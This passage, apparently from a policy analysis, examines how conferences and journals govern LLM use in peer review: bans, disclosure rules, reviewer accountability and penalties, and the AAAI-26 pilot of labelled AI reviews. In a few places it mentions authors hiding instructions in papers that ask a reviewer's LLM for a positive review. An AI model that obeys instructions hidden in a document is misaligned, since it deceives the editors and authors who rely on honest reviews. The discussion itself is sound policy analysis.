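A ban's limits are less clear in practice than they sound. ICML's conservative policy excused inadvertent LLM use in web search and in spelling and grammar checkers, yet at least one area chair, asked which LLMs they had used, named the writing assistant Grammarly. CVPR forbids LLMs in every part of reviewing, but its list of punishable conduct mentions only reviews that LLMs generated or "substantially assisted". A CVPR reviewer who fixes three sentences with ChatGPT therefore breaks the rule but might not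 be punished. ECCV's list uses the same wording without "substantially".

### The cost to honest reviewers

Critics complain that restrictions nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". A ban takes away help with reading and writing only from the reviewers who obey it. People who review in a second language probably lose the most. About a third of the survey's respondents had not spent three years at an institution where English was the main working language, and the earlier ICML surveys found that many reviewers would struggle without writing help.

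The randomised trial at ICML 2026 found that banning LLM use had only a small drawback on average. Reviews under the conservative policy were slightly shorter, and reviewers were about as confident as those under the permissive one. But the organisers let everyone who had asked for LLM help use it, so the result is weak evidence of how a universal ban would affect them.

An exception for language help would spare reviewers who need it. ICDAR's *Reviewing Guidelines* bar reviewers for the document-analysis conference from having an LLM write their reviews but let them use one to check short phrases. The organisers then have to tell corrected phrases from generated ones, which a full ban was meant to make unnecessary.

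Supporters answer that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it. Haffner's leak of the rosiglitazone paper was no reason for journals to stop asking reviewers to keep papers confidential. A ban also deters some people from using an LLM. Among the ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used one, 61.7% gave the policy as a reason.

This reply has some force, but it depends on how many people disobey. More than a fifth of the conservative-policy reviewers in the survey admitted using an LLM, which is too many to call occasional lapses. Authors who had asked for reviews without LLMs could not tell whether they had received them. A ban also gives rule-breakers a reason to hide what they did, just as supervisors who share a manuscript without permission have a reason not to name the student who helped.

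### Evidence that would count against a ban

In the ICML trial, papers received almost the same scores and acceptance rates under either policy. If limited LLM use made reviewers much harsher or more lenient, the averages should have differed. They could still have matched if LLMs raised some papers' scores and lowered others', or if reviewers of the same paper began to repeat one another. Rule-breaking under both policies would also have made any difference harder to see.

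NeurIPS designed a more direct comparison for 2026. For each paper, it planned to randomly assign participating reviewers to work alone, use an LLM with little guidance, or use one with more structured guidance. If reviewers with an LLM found as many real errors as those without, and disagreed with one another as often, people who favour a ban because they fear worse or less independent reviews would have good reason to change their minds.

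Some people object to LLMs in peer review however capable the models are, because their objection is about what reviewers owe authors. What authors want should matter more to them than how well LLMs review. If ICML let authors choose whether their reviewers could use LLMs, without asking anything in return, and nearly all of them allowed it, it would be hard to argue that reviewers owe it to authors not to use them.

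## The case for allowing AI with mandatory disclosure

Supporters of disclosure think AI help with a review is legitimate if the editor or area chair knows about it and can take it into account. If three reviewers ask for the same missing experiment and all declare that the request came from ChatGPT, the area chair knows to count it roughly once and to check it. Under a ban, reviewers who use AI anyway have to hide it, so the area chair never learns where the request came from.

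*AI's Latest Casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that under ICML's permissive policy, an author could not tell whether a reviewer's LLM had corrected the style or written the whole review. It proposes that reviewers declare how they used AI and how much. *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, adds that inconsistent rules make AI use less transparent without slowing its adoption. The claim about adoption is too strong, since most of the ICML reviewers who explained why they had avoided LLMs gave the policy as a reason.

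### ICLR 2026 and the November complaints

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any LLM use, even for grammar, and to take responsibility for whatever the LLM produced. It based the disclosure rule on its code of ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge every contribution to their work. The responsibility rule meant that a reviewer could not blame a chatbot for an invented reference. If an author hid a request for a positive review in the paper and the reviewer's LLM followed it, ICLR would hold both the author and the reviewer responsible for collusion. A reviewer who breached confidentiality by using an LLM could lose all of their own submissions, even if they had disclosed the use.

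In November 2025, authors complained publicly that some ICLR reviews looked AI-written, and one analysis estimated that AI had generated 21% of the conference's reviews. ICLR responded on November 19 by restating both rules. It warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers desk-rejected. It would use detectors only to help flag suspicious reviews for area chairs to examine. ICLR also asked authors who had received such reviews to send the chairs evidence in a confidential message.

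Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) asked why an author would report a favourable AI-written review. Few would, so most complaints will concern harsh reviews, and a chatbot's undeserved praise can easily go unnoticed.

ICLR had promised a public update on the papers it rejected and the "irresponsible reviewers". In a retrospective the following March, ICLR (2026) explained that it had run two detectors on all 75,000-plus reviews. If both judged a review to be entirely LLM-generated, ICLR emailed the area chair, who could consider this when deciding whether to flag the review as low quality. Reviewers who were repeatedly flagged this way would lose their place in the reviewing pool.

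The retrospective does not give the number of reviewers removed or mention anyone who lost a paper because of an AI-written review. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions that year, but this figure covers every kind of violation, including papers with invented references.

Failing to disclose seems to have mattered little by itself. ICLR did not want to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing if their judgements were reasonable, although those who had not disclosed it had broken the rule. In practice, ICLR policed the quality of reviews. A security breach probably made this harder. ICLR had been relying on area chairs to identify bad reviews, but in the middle of the discussion period someone collected and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs, and ICLR had to assign new area chairs to the papers.

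### The 2027 rule: file your own notes

Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for 2027, a reviewer who uses an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review must provide their original, self-written assessment and their interactions with the LLM in an accompanying text box. If the conversation has several turns, ICLR asks for the reviewer's input at every turn. Senior area chairs and programme chairs may use the original assessment to check the review, but authors do not see it. ICLR also encourages reviewers to skip the LLM and submit the original text, because it and the authors care more about a reviewer's "unedited thoughts".

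ICLR considers it misrepresentation if a reviewer uses AI to write the original assessment or submits a final review that differs substantially from that assessment. ICLR may then desk-reject all of the reviewer's papers or limit what the reviewer can submit to future conferences. It may impose the same penalties if the review contains LLM-generated falsehoods or is of poor quality.

Suppose a reviewer reads a paper on a new training method and types some notes. The method seems to work, but the paper compares it with only one older method, and the proof relies on an unstated assumption. The reviewer leans towards rejection. English is the reviewer's third language, so they ask a chatbot to make the notes clear and polite. The final review is three times as long but has the same two criticisms and the same verdict. The reviewer files the notes and the prompt, and the review should be allowed.

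A second reviewer writes "nice idea, weak baselines, probably reject" in their notes, then uploads the paper and asks the chatbot for its weaknesses. The submitted review lists six, five of which are not in the notes, a substantial mismatch that the prompt explains. This reviewer should fail even if all five criticisms are correct, because the review presents the chatbot's assessment as the reviewer's own.

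Other cases are harder. While polishing the first reviewer's notes, the chatbot might flag a number in the text that contradicts a table. The reviewer confirms the contradiction and adds the point. The final review now contains a criticism that the original assessment lacks, but it is a better review, and the record shows where the criticism came from. ICLR does not define "substantial", so the chairs would have to decide whether to accept the review, and a sensible chair would accept it.

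A dishonest reviewer could also generate the review with AI first and then type matching "original" notes that would look genuine. A conference could make this harder by collecting every reviewer's notes before the review form opens, though a dishonest reviewer could still consult a chatbot before writing them.

Checking also takes time. If ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, as Hiemstra wrote, and each gets four reviews, there will be about 240,000 reviews. Even if only a tenth come with an LLM record, the chairs cannot closely read 24,000 reviews and their records. They will probably look at those that a detector flags or an author complains about.

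The first evidence from the autumn 2026 reviews is anecdotal. 机器之心 collected complaints, including one about a review that reportedly opened with "Certainly!", which looks like pasted chatbot text. The paper's authors could not see the text box, so they could not know whether the reviewer had declared anything. ICLR could settle the matter by publishing how many reviewers filed a record, how many records the chairs checked and how many reviewers they punished.

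### What publishers and journals ask for

Journals have also moved towards disclosure. Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, used to forbid reviewers from putting even their own report into an AI tool to improve the language. *Generative AI Policies*, from the Indonesian university Universitas Jenderal Soedirman, reproduces this older wording. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* now lets reviewers use AI to improve a report's language and structure or to search for background literature. Reviewers must use a tool that does not keep, share or learn from what they enter, and must name the tool and its purpose in the report.

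Elsevier still bars reviewers from uploading any part of the manuscript. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, August 2026) told reviewers to be certain they were not sharing any of the paper's text, data, figures or findings. This makes it awkward to polish a report with AI, because a useful criticism, such as "the improvement disappears on the larger dataset", usually reveals a finding. A reviewer who follows the rule strictly can polish only the vaguer parts of the report. Elsevier is developing AI features for reviewers within its own editorial system, which might remove the difficulty.

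The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks reviewers to disclose which tool they used and why. It allows them to upload a manuscript to a system that cannot assure confidentiality only if the authors explicitly agree. According to Journal Metrics, reviewers must also ask the journal's permission before they use AI. An editor can therefore refuse AI use beforehand, while Elsevier's editors learn about the AI help when they receive the report.

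Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, told reviewers in 2024 not to upload manuscripts to AI tools and to declare any AI support for evaluating a paper's claims (*AI use by peer reviewers*). A reviewer who used AI only to polish the prose of a review would apparently not have had to declare it.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has not settled the details. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), an account of a COPE forum, urged reviewers to disclose even AI polishing. But in June 2026, The Scholarly Kitchen still found COPE's guidance unclear about what reviewers may use AI for. COPE does want journals to investigate AI-related misconduct under their existing ethics rules, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Responsible use of AI in peer review*.

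PREreview publishes reviews of preprints, papers posted online before a journal accepts them. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explains that, under PREreview's October 2026 policy, a review with declared AI use will carry an "AI-supported review" label near the top. PREreview will not add it to the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. Reviewers need not declare using AI to polish a few sentences, because PREreview fears that readers would hold this against people writing in a second language. They must declare it if AI cleaned up or translated the whole review.

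| Body | What reviewers must disclose | Who sees it | May they upload the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Their own assessment and their LLM interactions | Senior area chairs and programme chairs | The 2026 rules barred any use that breached confidentiality |
| Elsevier | Tool and purpose, except for basic spelling and grammar checks | Readers of the report | No |
| ICMJE | Tool and purpose | Readers of the report | Only if the tool is confidential or the authors agree |
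| Springer Nature, 2024 | AI support for evaluating the paper's claims | Readers of the report | No |
| PREreview | Any AI help beyond light polishing | Everyone | Never the whole preprint |
| COPE | No detailed rule for reviewers as of June 2026 | | |

A common standard for disclosing AI use in peer review will take time. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) covers only research articles for now. The council accepts that peer review reports also need shared expectations, but considers it hard enough to reach agreement on articles alone.

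### Will honest reviewers suffer for it?

At the COPE forum, Viktor Wang of California State University said that "AI transparency is not about shame", but readers may still think less of work that discloses AI use. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a preprint from May 2026, cites a controlled experiment by Li and colleagues in which disclosing AI help lowered the average quality ratings of manuscripts and made evaluators disagree more. Both effects were strongest when AI had generated content and weaker when it had done minor editing. The preprint criticizes journals for telling authors to be open but rarely telling reviewers and editors how to interpret what authors disclose.

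The experiment concerned manuscripts, but an area chair could easily react to a review in the same way. Some of that reaction would be reasonable. An area chair cannot recheck every criticism and relies partly on the reviewer having done so, so it matters if a chatbot supplied the list of weaknesses. But discounting a careful review because its writer had help with English would be unfair. PREreview addresses this by exempting light polishing, and ICLR does so by hiding the record from authors, who might otherwise use it to attack a review they disliked.

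ICLR's protection has a drawback. The conference names senior area chairs and programme chairs as users of the record, but not the area chair who weighs a paper's reviews and has the most use for it. A conference could show the declarations to a random half of its area chairs and compare how much weight the two groups gave to reviews of similar quality. If area chairs gave less weight to reviews that AI had only polished, the organisers would have good reason to change the instructions or hide declarations of that kind of help.

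### A form that asks useful questions

A box marked "I used AI" is little help to an area chair, because the reviewer may have looked up a word or had AI write the whole review. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* calls for reviewers to declare the tool, its version and its role. QIP, a quantum information conference, asks for some of this detail. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* describes a review form with a field for the nature and extent of the reviewer's AI use.

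Authors already write more detailed disclosures. ICLR's 2027 rules require every paper to include a section on AI use, and ICLR supplies a sample to show how much detail it expects. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues for similar requirements across the mathematical sciences and opens with an example disclosure. Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, recall forgotten words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all of the text without it. Readers can use the disclosure to decide which parts to double-check.

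A form for reviewers could get the same information with a few short questions.

| Question | Example answer | What the area chair learns |
|---|---|---|
| What did you use AI for? | Explaining the main proof and correcting my English | Whether AI took part in the judgement |
| Which tool and account? | ChatGPT, through my university | Whether several reviewers relied on the same system |
| What did you give it? | Two pages of the appendix and my draft review | Whether the paper may have leaked |
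| Had you already reached a verdict? | Not when I asked about the proof | Whether AI could have influenced it |
| Which criticisms came from AI, and how did you check them? | The unstated assumption; I reworked the proof by hand | Which points need a second look |

Most reviewers could answer a disclosure question in a minute or two. The conference could ask for prompts and original notes only if AI had contributed to the criticisms. ICLR requires the same record from a reviewer who used an LLM to fix one sentence as from one who used it to rewrite the whole review. This gives fluent writers a reason not to use an LLM, but it adds work for reviewers who need help with the language.

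### Reviewers who say nothing

Better disclosure questions do not ensure truthful answers. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (December 2026) described receiving three requests in two months to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, who declined to act. Munger was judging by the prose and could have been wrong about a paper, but disclosure is in effect voluntary if a journal will not look into such complaints.

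Both ICLR and PREreview also give reviewers a reason not to disclose AI use. At ICLR, only reviewers who disclose give the chairs notes and prompts to compare with the review, and these could be used as evidence against them. At PREreview, reviewers who disclose lose credit they would otherwise have kept. PREreview investigates suspicious patterns, such as several long reviews with the same structure in a short time, but it would probably not catch someone who submits one AI-generated review a month.

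Supporters can reply that mandatory disclosure makes it an offence to use an LLM without saying so. If a reviewer leaves the disclosure form blank and the review opens with "Certainly!", the chairs need not establish whether the LLM was used to assess the paper or only to polish the wording. They still have to show that the reviewer used one, which is hard when the text contains no obvious sign of it.

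Different rules would also lead some reviewers to disclose help they now keep quiet about. Few of the supervisors described in McDowell and colleagues' survey cited the lack of a box on the form as the reason for withholding a junior reviewer's name, while many more cited a ban on junior reviewers or a lack of permission. This suggests that adding a box will achieve little while the help itself is forbidden, and that permitting the help might lead some reviewers to disclose it.

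Organisers could also stop singling out reviewers who disclose AI use. They could require original notes from every reviewer, which would take time, or provide an LLM inside the reviewing site that records its use automatically. Neither would catch someone who uses a private chatbot in another window.

Reviewers are unlikely to be completely honest on a signed form. More than a third of reviewers under the permissive policy told Kim and colleagues that they had done something forbidden, but that survey was anonymous. An ICLR reviewer who admits this on a signed form could lose every paper they have submitted. ICLR could estimate how many reviewers don't disclose LLM use by running its own anonymous survey and comparing the share who report using an LLM with the share who filed a record.

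## The case for judging the review, and who answers for its errors

An area chair who suspects that a chatbot wrote a review can rarely prove it, but can check whether its criticisms are true. Some researchers conclude that conferences should stop asking how a review was made. Reviewers could use any tools they liked, as long as the paper stayed confidential, and would answer for everything they submitted. Many of the ICML participants whom Kim and colleagues surveyed proposed something like this because they thought nobody could police the use of AI tools. Some wanted bad reviewers banned from reviewing or submitting for several years.

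Judging only the finished review holds a reviewer who skims the paper and one who pastes in a chatbot's mistake equally responsible for their errors. That seems fair to the author, who is harmed just as much either way. It also allows AI help that improves a review. One respondent wrote that "if the reviewer can personally defend every claim in the review, ownership is preserved". Others wanted the analysis itself to come from the reviewer, which this approach does not require.

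Conferences already accept half of this view, that reviewers should answer for their reviews. Kim and colleagues examined reviewing policies from 2025 and 2026 and found that all of them held reviewers accountable, including those that banned LLMs. ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026, a conference on language models, prohibited no particular kind of AI help and relied on disclosure and accountability. ICML makes reviewers "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews", whatever AI tools they use. The force of these rules depends on what happens when a review is wrong.

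### One false criticism

Suppose a paper on a new training method gets three favourable reviews. A fourth reviewer recommends rejection, claiming that a 2023 paper already proved the main theorem. The 2023 paper exists, but its theorem covers only a much simpler case. The reviewer asked a chatbot whether the work was original and copied the answer. The area chair recommends rejection because of this objection, and the programme chairs, who run the conference, agree. The table shows who would answer for the mistake under ICML 2026's rules.

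| Who | What they answer for | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Everything in the review | Reply to the review |
| Area chair | Obtaining at least three good reviews and weighing them | Send a confidential comment |
| Programme chairs | The final decision and investigations of misconduct | Report suspected misconduct |
| AI company | Nothing | Nothing |

The reply is the authors' best chance to answer a mistaken objection. They know their own theorem and can explain in a paragraph why the older one does not cover it. ICML 2026 required reviewers to write a final justification that took the reply into account. A reviewer who understood the mathematics would probably withdraw the objection, but one who had copied it from a chatbot might not be able to follow the reply and might go back to the chatbot for help. In the survey, 15.3% of permissive-policy reviewers had used an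 LLM to understand, evaluate or answer authors' replies.

If the reviewer does not concede, the area chair can still save the paper. ICML let area chairs discount a review if the reviewer did not adequately answer a reasonable reply. They could also ask for a revision or assess the paper themselves. But ICML's 1,728 area chairs each had about 14 papers and more than 50 reviews. The area chair would have to read two theorems closely to settle this dispute, and might not work in that subfield.

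Of the area chairs who described how they had used an LLM, 45.8% had asked it to synthesise the reviews. A summary might reduce the false claim to "concerns about originality", which nobody can check. Some area chairs evidently did not know about the ban in their instructions. Of the area chairs who explained why they had avoided LLMs, 30.5% gave policy-related reasons, such as not knowing whether they were allowed to use them.

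The programme chairs depend on the area chair's account because they cannot read thousands of papers. ICML's form for reporting ethics violations is meant for misconduct, not honest mistakes about a theorem. ICML also warned that it might not be able to answer every email, and neither its FAQ nor its ethics rules describe a way to appeal a decision. ECCV apparently offered one in 2026. PulseAugur's *ECCV 2026 opens paper decision appeals process* reproduces a Reddit post about a form that let authors appeal on listed grounds, such as policy errors.

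Most authors in this position will revise the paper and submit it elsewhere, which takes months. Some withdraw earlier. The Decoder reported that one team withdrew its ICLR 2026 submission in protest after four negative reviews, accusing the reviewers of generating feedback with AI and not reading the paper. The withdrawal made the complaint public but did not help the paper.

There is good reason to hold the reviewer responsible for the errors, because only the reviewer had both the paper and the chatbot's answer and could have compared the answer with the 2023 theorem. The company that made the chatbot never agreed to review anything, and the author does not know which company it was. If the conference had supplied the chatbot, its organisers would deserve some of the blame for mistakes they could have foreseen.

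### What authors and readers cannot see

Reviewers "sign" their reviews only in the sense that the organisers know their names. ICML forbids authors to try to find out who reviewed them. This spares bad reviewers embarrassment, but it also protects honest reviewers from more serious harm. After the leak of its reviewers' identities, ICLR received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The same leak exposed chairs who handled papers in natural-language processing. The organisers replaced chairs on nine of these papers, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage*.

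Confidentiality also hides reviews. ICML releases the reviews of papers it accepts, so outsiders are least likely to see the reviews that did the most damage. Outsiders can't tell how often a false criticism gets a paper rejected at ICML, because they would need to see the rejected paper, its reviews and the discussion between the reviewers and the area chair.

A conference can publish its reviews without naming the reviewers. ICLR does this, and said that public reviews let the community spot problems "only visible at scale". Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 machine learning researchers in which respondents thought open reviews could help deter AI-generated ones. Misconduct can also affect a reviewer's reputation without being made public. ICML keeps a list of people who have violated its ethics standards and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

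### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers are also responsible for what they fail to notice. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and published a list of 100 invented citations in 51 of them. Fortune (2026) counted at least 53 papers. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers. GPTZero had an interest in finding problems its product can detect, but anyone can look up a citation, so its list is much easier to verify than a claim that AI wrote some text.

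GPTZero had earlier found 50 invented citations in ICLR 2026 submissions, but those papers were still under review, so reviewers had time to catch the fakes. At least one did. The Decoder described a submission whose reference list included made-up titles and co-authors called "Jane Doe". The reviewer gave it a strong reject, and the authors eventually withdrew it.

A reviewer who misses an invented reference has made a fairly forgivable mistake. Someone reviewing six papers that each cite 50 others would have to look up 300 references, and software can do most of that work. ICLR ran an automated check for invented references on its submissions, but the check also flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people then looked at each flagged submission, and ICLR desk-rejected those with confirmed inventions. ICML asked area chairs to report any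 submission with two invented references. If a submission had only one and otherwise looked genuine, they were to alert the authors in the meta-review.

Missing a flaw in the argument is more serious and seems to be common. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, could find some flaws. This supports the case for judging the review, because a ban would stop reviewers from using an LLM to look for errors they might miss.

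One weakness of judging the review itself is that a favourable review of a flawed paper may look exactly like a favourable review of a sound one. An area chair can check the criticisms a review contains, but reviewers can be held responsible for missing an error only after somebody else has found it.

### Rejecting a reviewer's own papers

Organisers have few ways to punish volunteer reviewers, so many threaten to reject the reviewers' own papers. They disagree about which reviews deserve this. ICCV counts a review as "highly irresponsible" if it is one sentence long, irrelevant to the paper or generated by an LLM, or if it overlooks substantial parts of the paper. It excludes misunderstandings and differences of opinion, so the reviewer who misread the 2023 theorem would probably escape punishment unless the chairs could show that an LLM had written the review, which judging the review itself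 was meant to make unnecessary.

CVPR's broader definition includes "factual errors suggesting superficial reading". This could cover the false claim about the theorem, but also a careful reviewer's honest mistake. In practice, conferences have punished few people for poor reviews. EMNLP, a natural-language processing conference, judged 69 of its 13,048 reviewers "highly irresponsible" in 2025. That year CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because of their authors' conduct as reviewers, according to an announcement reposted by CSPaper. ICML rejected many more papers in 2026, but it did so because reviewers had broken the ban on LLMs, regardless of the quality of their reviews.

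Each of these papers may have had co-authors who did nothing wrong. The best argument for punishing them too is that the whole team is responsible for reviewing. Their paper takes up the time of about four reviewers, and in return they name a reciprocal reviewer to fulfill that duty for all of them. If the paper were safe however badly that person reviewed, the team would have little reason to choose someone conscientious. The threat of punishment also gives colleagues a reason to discourage one another from cheating.

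Agarwal and colleagues make a related argument about authors who hide instructions to LLMs in a paper or submit low-quality AI-generated work. ICML may reject every paper by anyone listed as an author on such a submission, even if they did not know about the abuse. Agarwal and colleagues urge the leaders of research groups to be vigilant. A group leader can reasonably be expected to inspect a paper that carries their name.

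The rules hold co-authors responsible for each other's reviews, which they are mostly forbidden to see because reviewers may not share the papers they are assessing without permission. ICML encourages first-time reviewers to find a mentor, such as their research advisor, to oversee their reviewing, but that does not help a co-author at another university check the reviews.

The size of the penalty also depends little on the offence. If a reviewer has five papers under submission, twenty colleagues might lose a publication, including a student with no other paper that year, while a reviewer with no submissions loses nothing. ICML flagged 506 reviewers for breaking its ban. Agarwal and colleagues report that 108 of them were not the reciprocal reviewer for any active submission, so this penalty could not affect them.

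Restricting the reviewer's future submissions would be fairer, because anyone who then chose to write a paper with that person would know the risk. ICLR's 2027 rules allow for such a restriction. It would deter less, since a student about to leave research may not care about next year's conference. Organisers could still reject the paper that named the reviewer when the reviewer deliberately broke a rule, and keep the milder penalty for careless work.

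Rights of appeal vary between conferences. ICLR offered an appeal to authors whose papers it rejected over invented references. When some authors appealed against EMNLP's rejections, the organisers replied that the programme chairs, the editors of ACL Rolling Review and an ethics committee had discussed the cases for two months. ICML said when it announced its rejections that a person had verified every flagged review, but it did not mention an appeal. An innocent co-author would find it hard to write an appeal anyway, because the flagged reviews are confidential.

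### Could an author sue?

Guest authors in medicine also faced few consequences. In *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, Stern and Lemmens (2011) noted that no university appeared to have publicly sanctioned one and proposed treating guest authorship as fraud. Medical journals typically require authors to sign a statement that they contributed substantially to the research, helped write or revise the article, and approved the final version. A guest author who signs it makes a false statement to gain a publication, and subscribers pay for an article that the journal would not knowingly have printed.

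Stern and Lemmens suggested that subscribers could sue together under RICO, a US law against racketeering that allows triple damages. If a $100 subscription buys 100 articles, each ghostwritten article costs a subscriber a dollar. The sums are small, and they hoped the threat of a lawsuit and damage to reputation would be the main deterrents.

They also wanted courts to punish drug companies that cite such articles as evidence. They cited a 1944 US Supreme Court case as precedent. Employees of Hartford, a glass company, had written an article praising its manufacturing method and persuaded a union president to sign it. Hartford then used the article to win a patent and a lawsuit. The Court wrote that "truth needs no disguise" and threw out the judgment, although Hartford insisted that the article was accurate.

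This is awkward for anyone who wants to judge only the finished review. The Court thought the article's accuracy did not excuse its false authorship, because readers would have treated it differently if they had known Hartford was behind it. An area chair might likewise give a criticism less weight if they learned it came from a chatbot. But Hartford stood to gain from the article, while a chatbot normally gains nothing from a paper's rejection.

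Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry (2012), in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, liked the fraud theory but doubted that any law firm would take such cases for so little money. They thought injured patients had a better claim if their doctors had relied on an article that misrepresented a drug's safety. They also pointed to laws against defrauding government health programmes and paying kickbacks to doctors. In 2004, Pfizer paid $430 million to settle a case that included allegations that it paid doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles. Even so, Bosch and colleagues knew of no published case that named guest authors as defendants.

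These theories fit a conference reviewer badly. The closest parallel to the guest author's form is the false statement made by an ICML reviewer who used an LLM and then affirmed that they had followed the ban. If the conference judged only the review, reviewers would have no such statement to sign, and a mistake made in good faith is not fraud. A rejected author would also struggle to prove that the conference would otherwise have accepted the paper, since ICML accepts only slightly more than a quarter of its submissions. No patient has been injured, no public money is at stake, and a court would first have to identify the reviewer. A successful lawsuit would probably frighten away many volunteers who had done nothing wrong.

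### The cost of checking

The main objection to judging the review is the time it takes. A chatbot can write a confident paragraph about a theorem in seconds, but an expert may need an hour to show that the paragraph is wrong. If an area chair spent 20 minutes checking one doubtful claim in each of 50 reviews, that would take almost 17 hours. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026) invites researchers to decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated, on the grounds that expert judgement is scarce and reviewers may be selective about where they use it. An area chair could give the same reason for declining to check an AI-generated review.

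Area chairs who do not have time to check a review may be swayed by how it looks. At ICML 2026, area chairs gave higher quality ratings to longer reviews. Those reviews may have been more thorough, but length itself may also raise ratings. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators rated reviews higher when researchers had padded them without adding useful information. A reviewer's stated confidence does not help much in judging a review either. Another experiment that Kim and colleagues cite found no correlation between confidence and review quality.

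Supporters can partly answer this objection by making reviewers do more of the work. If a reviewer says that an earlier paper already proved the main theorem, the review form could require the earlier theorem's number and exact statement. In the example, the area chair would then see within minutes that the older theorem covers a simpler case. A chatbot could fill in those fields too, but an invented theorem is much easier to expose than a vague complaint about originality.

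Authors will also check hostile reviews on their own initiative, but not favourable ones. Random audits would cover both. ICML's main track had about 90,000 reviews. If experts spent an hour on each of 900 of them, the work would come to about half an hour per area chair, and a reviewer with six papers would have roughly a 6% chance of being audited. That might deter careless reviewing if the penalty were serious. It would not help most papers rejected because of a false criticism, since 99% of reviews would go unaudited.

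## The case for openly labelled AI reviews run by the conference

Experts can audit only a small share of reviews, but an AI system can read every submission to a large conference within a day. Many reviewers already use AI privately, and supporters of official AI reviews want the conference to use it openly. The organisers choose the system, label everything it writes and keep a record of how it worked. People still score the papers and decide which to accept.

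An area chair can count a labelled AI review as one opinion, but cannot do so when several reviewers secretly submit the same chatbot's opinion as their own. The organisers can also choose an AI provider whose privacy terms they have checked, and no reviewer has to sign a review they did not write.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried openly labelled AI reviews at its 2026 conference, which received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review got one AI review and at least two human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours for under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the computing credits.

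Simply asking a chatbot to review a paper tends to produce a poor review, so the team split the job into stages. Software converted each PDF into text, and the model received both the PDF and the text. It then looked for problems in the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, one stage at a time. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It combined its findings into a draft review, checked it for unsupported claims and mistakes, and revised it.

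Another automated check looked for problems such as text that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected the cases it flagged. The team also ran the main stages on 30% of the papers and read the results before continuing with the rest. It saved the logs from every stage so that someone could later trace where a criticism came from.

AAAI's AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. Authors, reviewers and chairs could see which review came from the AI system. The conference reviews papers in two phases, and chairs could use the AI review when deciding which papers went on to the second. Only authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the AI review with the rejection, so they could not correct a mistake in it before the decision.

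### What authors and reviewers thought of the AI reviews

Biswas and colleagues invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate both kinds of review and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from -2 to 2. The table gives the difference between the average ratings for eight of the nine qualities surveyed. A positive number favours the AI reviews.

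| Quality | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points people had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | -0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | -0.22 |
| Keeping minor issues in proportion | -0.38 |

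Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. These ratings need some discounting because people chose whether to respond and knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors were also more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs. Only 12 responses came from area chairs rating an AI review, although area chairs have to decide how much weight to give these reviews.

Comparisons by people who don't know which reviews are AI-generated would be more convincing. King and Worthington mention one in which two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human reviews on five of seven criteria. They also mention a study of 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open in which the human reviewers did better, raising more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

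In written comments on the AAAI pilot, people complained most often that the AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty and importance. They also described long lists of minor faults, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of particular fields. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These results are a good reason to have both AI and human reviews.

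The team also tested the system on 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted error. The full system caught 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It caught 76.4% of errors in correctness but only 44.8% of errors about a paper's significance. An LLM planted the errors and another model judged whether the review had caught them, so the system may do better or worse on the mistakes researchers make.

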